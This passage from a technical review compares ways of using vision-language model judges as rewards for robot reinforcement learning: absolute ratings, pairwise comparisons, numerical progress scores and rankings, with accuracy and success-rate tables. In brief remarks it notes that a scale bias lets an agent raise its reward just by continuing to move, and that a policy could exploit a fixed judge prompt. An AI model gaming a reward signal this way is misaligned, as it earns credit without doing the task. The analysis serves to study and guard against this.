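| Judge that always answers "bad" | 1,000 | 0 | 95% | 0 of 50 |

The judge that always answers "bad" is useless for training but has a higher accuracy than the judge that recognises most successes. A developer therefore needs separate error rates for successes and failures, which are easy to calculate in a simulator.

Luu and colleagues report one accuracy figure per task but no average ratings. During expert attempts, the judge was right 90% of the time for sweeping a puck into a hole, 65% for opening a drawer and 67% for kicking a ball into a goal. These figures don't show whether the errors were mostly too harsh or too lenient. Expert attempts also contain far more successes than early training does.

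In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a judge score single images from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict the scores. On the drawer task, the reward model's output stayed at zero throughout an expert's successful attempt. The researchers think most of the training scores were 0, so predicting 0 everywhere kept the error small. Either a harsh judge or an accurate one could cause this saturation at the bottom of the scale.

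### Rare ratings and wrong ones

If every rating in a batch is "bad", the batch gives no information about where the boundaries between classes should lie. ERL-VLM therefore uses stratified sampling, which puts examples of every class in each batch, and gives rare classes more weight in the loss. These methods can't help before the judge has given a rare rating. If 2% of images deserve something better than "bad", even a perfect judge will rate all of the first 50 images "bad" about 36% of the time.

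Stratified sampling can also magnify errors. The judge that errs 10% of the time gives 140 good ratings in 1,000 examples, and 95 of them are wrong. These false successes make up 9.5% of a batch drawn at random, but about 34% of a batch in which half the examples must come from the good ratings. A larger share of the good ratings are wrong when real successes are rarer.

Luu and colleagues reduce the influence of wrong ratings by replacing the usual cross-entropy loss, −log P, with the mean absolute error, which here equals 2(1 − P). P is the probability the reward model gives to the judge's rating. The resulting update is the cross-entropy update multiplied by 2P, so a rating counts for less if the reward model gives it a low probability. For the segment with R = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.82 for "good" and 0.48 for "bad". However, a rare, correct "good" also counts for less if the reward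 model doesn't yet recognise success.

In tests that removed one change at a time, the new loss contributed most to the results. Stratified sampling and the class weights helped mainly with the puck and the drawer. Label smoothing, which assumes that a fixed share of the ratings is wrong, did not help.

### Two, three or four classes

The best number of classes depended on the task. Two classes worked best for sweeping the puck, which is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for opening the drawer, which can be partly open. Performance on both tasks was worse with four classes.

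Luu and colleagues suggest that four classes made the ratings more ambiguous and less consistent. Imbalance may also have contributed, because a fourth class divides the few promising images into even smaller groups. The prompts also gave the judge little help, since they named the classes without describing them. These results fit those from text judges, where finer scales helped only if the judge could use the extra steps.

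### Ratings against comparisons

The main alternative to rating is comparison. In RL-VLM-F, the judge decides which of two images is closer to the goal, and the reward model trains on these preferences. The method discards pairs in which the judge sees no difference. The other common baseline uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. The reward is the similarity between the camera image and the task description, so no judge chooses a number.

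Luu and colleagues compared the methods on three MetaWorld tasks and four types of ALFRED task, using as many queries for ratings as for comparisons. ERL-VLM did best in six of the seven cases. RL-VLM-F did about as well as ERL-VLM at opening a drawer but nearly failed in ALFRED, where it had only 75 comparisons per task. Performance with CLIP rewards often fluctuated during training.

Comparing pairs of images doesn't remove the imbalance between successes and failures, though the researchers say it reduces the effect because one of the two images usually wins. If only 5% of images show success, both images in a random pair show failure about 90% of the time. The judge then has to find a difference in partial progress, discard the pair or invent a preference.

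A later comparison ranked the two methods in the opposite order. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) retrained both as baselines for their own method, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | ERL-VLM (ratings) | RL-VLM-F (comparisons) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 80.7 | 80.0 | 1.3 |
| Sweep Into | 24.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Drawer Open | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
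| Button Press | 33.3 | 0.0 | 20.7 |
| Dial Turn | 2.7 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Hammer | 9.3 | 72.7 | 11.3 |
| Peg Insert | 9.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 37.0 | 56.8 | 4.8 |

Ni and colleagues had no stake in which of the older methods performed better. The new tasks explain part of the reversal, since comparisons did far better on Dial Turn and Hammer, which Luu and colleagues had not used. But comparisons also did better on Sweep Into, which both studies used. Ni and colleagues also used a different judge and about half as many ratings per run, and with only three runs, chance may have contributed too.

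Ni and colleagues blame the coarseness of the ratings, which may not show which moments matter in a delicate task. They didn't vary the number of classes, so this is a conjecture, and one of their measurements counts against it. Along expert attempts, the reward learned from ratings had a rank correlation of 0.48 with true progress, slightly above the 0.44 for the reward learned from comparisons. A reward can evidently rank the stages of a successful attempt fairly well and still guide a policy poorly through its failures.

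Comparisons also produced many ties. The judge gave no preference for 42.8% of image pairs, chose correctly on 41.6% and incorrectly on 15.6%. With short videos instead of single images, it gave no preference for 33.5% of pairs and chose correctly on 51.5%. Part of the problem with both ratings and comparisons may therefore be that a single image shows too little.

### Numerical progress scores

Other systems rate progress with numbers. *RoboReward* (2026) trained a vision-language model to grade the end of a robot's attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (perfect completion). *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) rescales these grades to between 0 and 1 for use as rewards. On *RoboReward*'s benchmark, the trained model was off by 0.67 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.69 and GPT-5 by 0.81.

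Some large errors come from misunderstanding the video, so a different scale wouldn't fix them. When the task was to open a drawer, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left it closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. The wording of the task also affects scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that scores on a 1-to-5 scale varied much more between paraphrases of an instruction than between repeated calls.

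Some systems also score progress during the attempt. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Among other things, they checked whether the scores rose when the robot made progress and fell when it lost progress, for example by dropping an object.

Two evaluators, RoboReward and one from *Large Reward Models* (2026), gave the same score before and after about three quarters of the transitions where the task state changed. The researchers attribute RoboReward's result to its five-grade scale, which is too coarse to register most changes. They also had to apply it to unfinished attempts, although its rubric describes final states. An unchanged score therefore isn't evidence that the model, like Fujinuma's judges, favours a particular number. Showing that would require the distribution of scores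 on balanced videos.

RoboReward was still good at selecting successful attempts when it scored each attempt as a whole. The 10% of attempts it scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random 10%. A developer could use such scores to select training examples, but they would be of little use as a reward for each step.

When progress stalled or reversed, nearly two thirds of the evaluators also gave scores that usually correlated more with elapsed time than with the state of the task. In one video, a robot reshelving books knocked over the shelf. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before. This is a scale-use bias because the score rises without any improvement in the work, and an agent could get a higher reward just by continuing to move.

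Noisy step scores can still be useful if they aren't used directly as the reward. In *CoRe*, the judge also estimates the importance of each video frame. Ni and colleagues found these estimates too noisy to use directly, so they used them only as a secondary signal for a reward model that learns mainly from comparisons. Adding the estimates raised the success rate of this part of the system from 12.7% to 49.3% on Hammer and from 0% to 36.0% on Peg Insert.

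### When the judge's earlier ratings are in view

In ALFRED, Gemini rates a whole series of actions in one reply, so the earlier ratings are in context when it generates the later ones. Text judges showed signs of anchoring both to earlier ratings in the same reply and to scores from previous rounds. The robot experiments measured other things, such as accuracy and consistency, so it is unknown whether earlier ratings influence later ones in these agents.

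Agreement between neighbouring ratings wouldn't show whether earlier ratings anchor later ones, because a drawer that is open at one step is usually open at the next. A proper test would keep the images the same, replace the first rating with a random one and measure whether the later ratings changed.

The closest evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who varied how much of the video the judge saw at once. They tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with two images at a time, with the whole sequence in order, and with GVL, a method that shuffles the frames.

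| Images in the prompt | Real losses of progress detected | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Two at a time | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| Whole sequence in order | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| Whole sequence, shuffled | 42.2% | 16.7% |

With the ordered sequence, the judge missed most losses of progress but raised few false alarms. The other six general-purpose models changed in the same direction between pairs and ordered sequences. Anchoring could produce this pattern if each score stays close to the one before. An expectation that robots make progress could also produce it, as could better use of context, which helps the judge ignore trivial changes. The shuffled version also used a different prompt, so the table can't separate these causes.

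### Ranking several attempts at once

A judge can avoid numbers by ranking several results in one prompt. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images by progress and trained reward models on the rankings. The table shows final success rates in percent over five runs, with four pairs or rankings per round of training.

| Feedback | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
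|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Pairs, one call each | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of three | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of four | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of five | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

A ranking of five images implies ten comparisons, so rankings gave the reward model far more training data than pairs did. Rankings nevertheless had no consistent advantage, and most of the differences could be chance, since standard errors were up to about 20 points. One weakness of a ranking is that it must order all five images even when they are equally unsuccessful, and the reward model then learns from that order. The pairwise methods drop a pair when the judge sees no difference.

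*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library for training agents that offers both absolute and relative scoring. It works with text agents, but the choice between the two modes would be the same for a robot. The absolute mode scores each attempt separately. The relative mode puts all the attempts in one prompt and requires a strict ranking, which Lyngkhoi and colleagues consider a better signal for GRPO. A strict ranking prevents ties even between equally good attempts, and it makes each score depend on the rest of the group.

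AgentTune picks the wording of the judge's prompt at random for each call, to stop a policy from exploiting one fixed prompt. In relative mode, all the attempts share one wording, so a wording that makes the judge harsher affects the whole group. In absolute mode, two attempts at the same task can get different wordings, and GRPO would treat the resulting difference in scores as a difference in quality. Choosing one wording per group would avoid this and still vary the prompt during training. Lyngkhoi and colleagues intend the judge mainly for evaluation, though, because calling it for every attempt would slow training.
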